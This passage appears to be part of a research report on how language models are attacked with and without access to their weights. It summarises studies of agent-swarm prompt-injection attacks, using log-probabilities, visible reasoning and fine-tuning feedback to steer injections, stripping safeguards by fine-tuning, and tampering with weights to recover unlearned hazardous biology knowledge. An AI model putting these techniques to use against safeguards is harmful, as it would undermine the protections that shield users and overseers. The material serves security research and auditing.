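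*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results of a query attack by 16 cooperating AI agents, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model. The attack could use up to 320 queries per task and aimed to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request.

| Target | Success within 150 queries | Success within 320 queries |
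|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

An attacker with the weights could hardly do better against the three open models. The weights might help against Gemini 4 Argon, but nobody outside Google can check. More queries would probably help too, since the success rate more than doubled between 150 and 320 queries. If a sealed phone took ten seconds to answer each query, 320 queries would take about 53 minutes.

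Success depended heavily on the attacking model. Three less capable Gemini models had no success against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. The tests left out the defenses that Google runs outside its models, which someone attacking the public service would have to get past.

An attack developed on one model's weights often works on closely related models. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who releases the weights of a small model but keeps those of a larger one from the same family private may therefore be giving attackers a useful surrogate for the larger model.

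### Probabilities, reasoning and fine-tuning services

Several kinds of gray-box access give an attacker some of what the weights would. For example, some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and an attacker can use these to tell whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding.

Attackers don't always need log-probabilities. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, developed an attack that gets its feedback from the model's written answers. It worked for jailbreaks, prompt injections and altered photos, and the average number of queries ranged from 5 to 450. Zhang and colleagues still consider an attacker who can see log-probabilities to be stronger.

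The text-only attack depends on the target being capable enough to give useful feedback. When Zhang and colleagues used it to make Qwen's vision models misjudge photos, it worked on 47.4% of them against the 72-billion-parameter model but only 5.3% against the 3-billion-parameter one. A small model on a phone may be harder to attack this way, but images made on surrogate models fooled the 3-billion-parameter model 66.6% of the time.

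A model's written reasoning helps attackers too. Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash attack another copy of itself. The attacker's success rate within 150 queries was 27% when the target's reasoning was hidden and 39% when it was visible. A provider can hide the reasoning, but someone running the model on their own computer can always read it.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload examples and get a private version of the model, which stays on the company's servers, along with numbers that show how training is going. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used these loss-like numbers to guide prompt injections against Google's Gemini models and succeeded 65–82% of the time, without seeing any weights.

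Fine-tuning services also let customers change a model's behavior. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. But the company running the service can screen the examples, monitor how the customer uses the altered model, and delete it.

### Changing the model

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it, edit individual weights, or alter the values passing between layers while it runs, all without the developer's cooperation. They can also share the altered copy with others, and no provider can refuse requests to it, log its use, or withdraw it.

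A jailbreak found with queries gives an attacker much less than the power to change the weights. It may work on one request and fail on the next, and the provider can block it once it becomes known. An attacker could instead train an imitation on the model's answers and change the imitation's weights, but it may lack the abilities they want. If the model is stored on a phone, sealing the phone prevents its owner from altering the model, as long as the owner can't get past the hardware's protections.

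An attacker who alters the model on their own phone does not change anyone else's copy. To harm other users, the attacker would have to either get them to install the altered version or use it against them, for example to write scam messages.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much more an attacker can do by changing a model than by choosing its inputs. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They tried to recover the knowledge with five input attacks and six attacks that changed the weights or the model's internal values. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores about 25%.

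| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best attack that changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting best balanced removing the knowledge with preserving other abilities. It lowered the score by 44 points, of which input attacks recovered two and changing the model recovered 40. Only TAR held up well, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had difficulty writing fluently.

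Fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. That is probably too little to teach a model the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 versions of the model. It also matched or beat a separate input attack on 60 of the 65. The UK AI Security Institute had kept that attack secret from the researchers who built the defenses.

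Two of the five input attacks used gradients, so an attacker limited to queries might have done even worse. But each attack had to find a single input that worked for every question, and inputs tailored to each question might have recovered more. All 65 versions came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and other models could behave differently.

### What auditors need to see

Auditors face the same choice between queries and weights when they check whether a model is safe. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, because it rules out every technique that needs the model's internals. The unlearning results support this argument. An auditor who could only query the model that used representation rerouting would have measured a score of at most 28% and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

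Che and colleagues argue that this matters even for models that stay on a server. The worst behavior an auditor finds with queries is a lower limit on how badly the model can behave, since someone may later find an input that elicits something worse. Attacks that change the model can help predict such behavior. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack, which was not among the four, would do. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include attacks that changed the model.

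The strongest reply is that queries test the system people will use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. An auditor who examines only the weights could miss a filter the company runs around the model, or fail a service over an attack that none of its customers could carry out. The paper doesn't claim that queries are always enough, and it leaves open when auditors need more.

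This reply is much weaker when the developer ships the model in a readable file. Users can then remove the filter and change the weights, so an audit has to include those changes to test what people will use. For a model that runs on a server, query tests come closer to what customers can do, while tests on the weights show what would happen if someone stole the file. The "de facto white-box" arrangement reduces the risk that the audit leaks the model, because it keeps auditors from copying the weights.

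### Developers' worst-case tests

OpenAI ran this kind of test in 2025 before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 120 billion parameters. It retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

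Retraining reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its other abilities. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, where the released model had never refused, retraining made little difference.

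The altered model was still less capable on average than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a service. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions fell short of its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI also found that other open models already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It hadn't retrained those models the same way, so their worst-case scores could be higher, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss even smaller.

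These conclusions apply to the models of August 2025. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that leading developers have since warned that their closed models may be reaching dangerous levels of ability. It adds that the best open models are only several months behind and finds that removing safeguards is getting easier. Wallace and colleagues put extra emphasis on how much gpt-oss would add to existing risks because developers cannot meaningfully intervene after a release.

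### How much a phone-sized model can do

At four bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes, too much for a phone's memory, while a model with four billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes. The smaller model's size limits what anyone can do with an altered copy, because removing refusals doesn't give a model abilities it never had.

Hofer and colleagues' 2026 tests give some idea of those limits. Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, completed fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks than Qwen3-4B. It was also harder to hijack, possibly because it used tools too poorly to carry out the attacker's instructions. A thief who removed its safeguards would still have a model that often failed at multi-step work. This evidence comes from one older model and a benchmark of office tasks, so it is a poor guide to what the newest phone models know about dangerous subjects.

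Small models are also improving. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level. For now, someone who wants a powerful model to alter can legally download one much larger than a phone model, so most phone models are worth stealing only for something the open ones lack, such as a company's private training data or a specialized skill.
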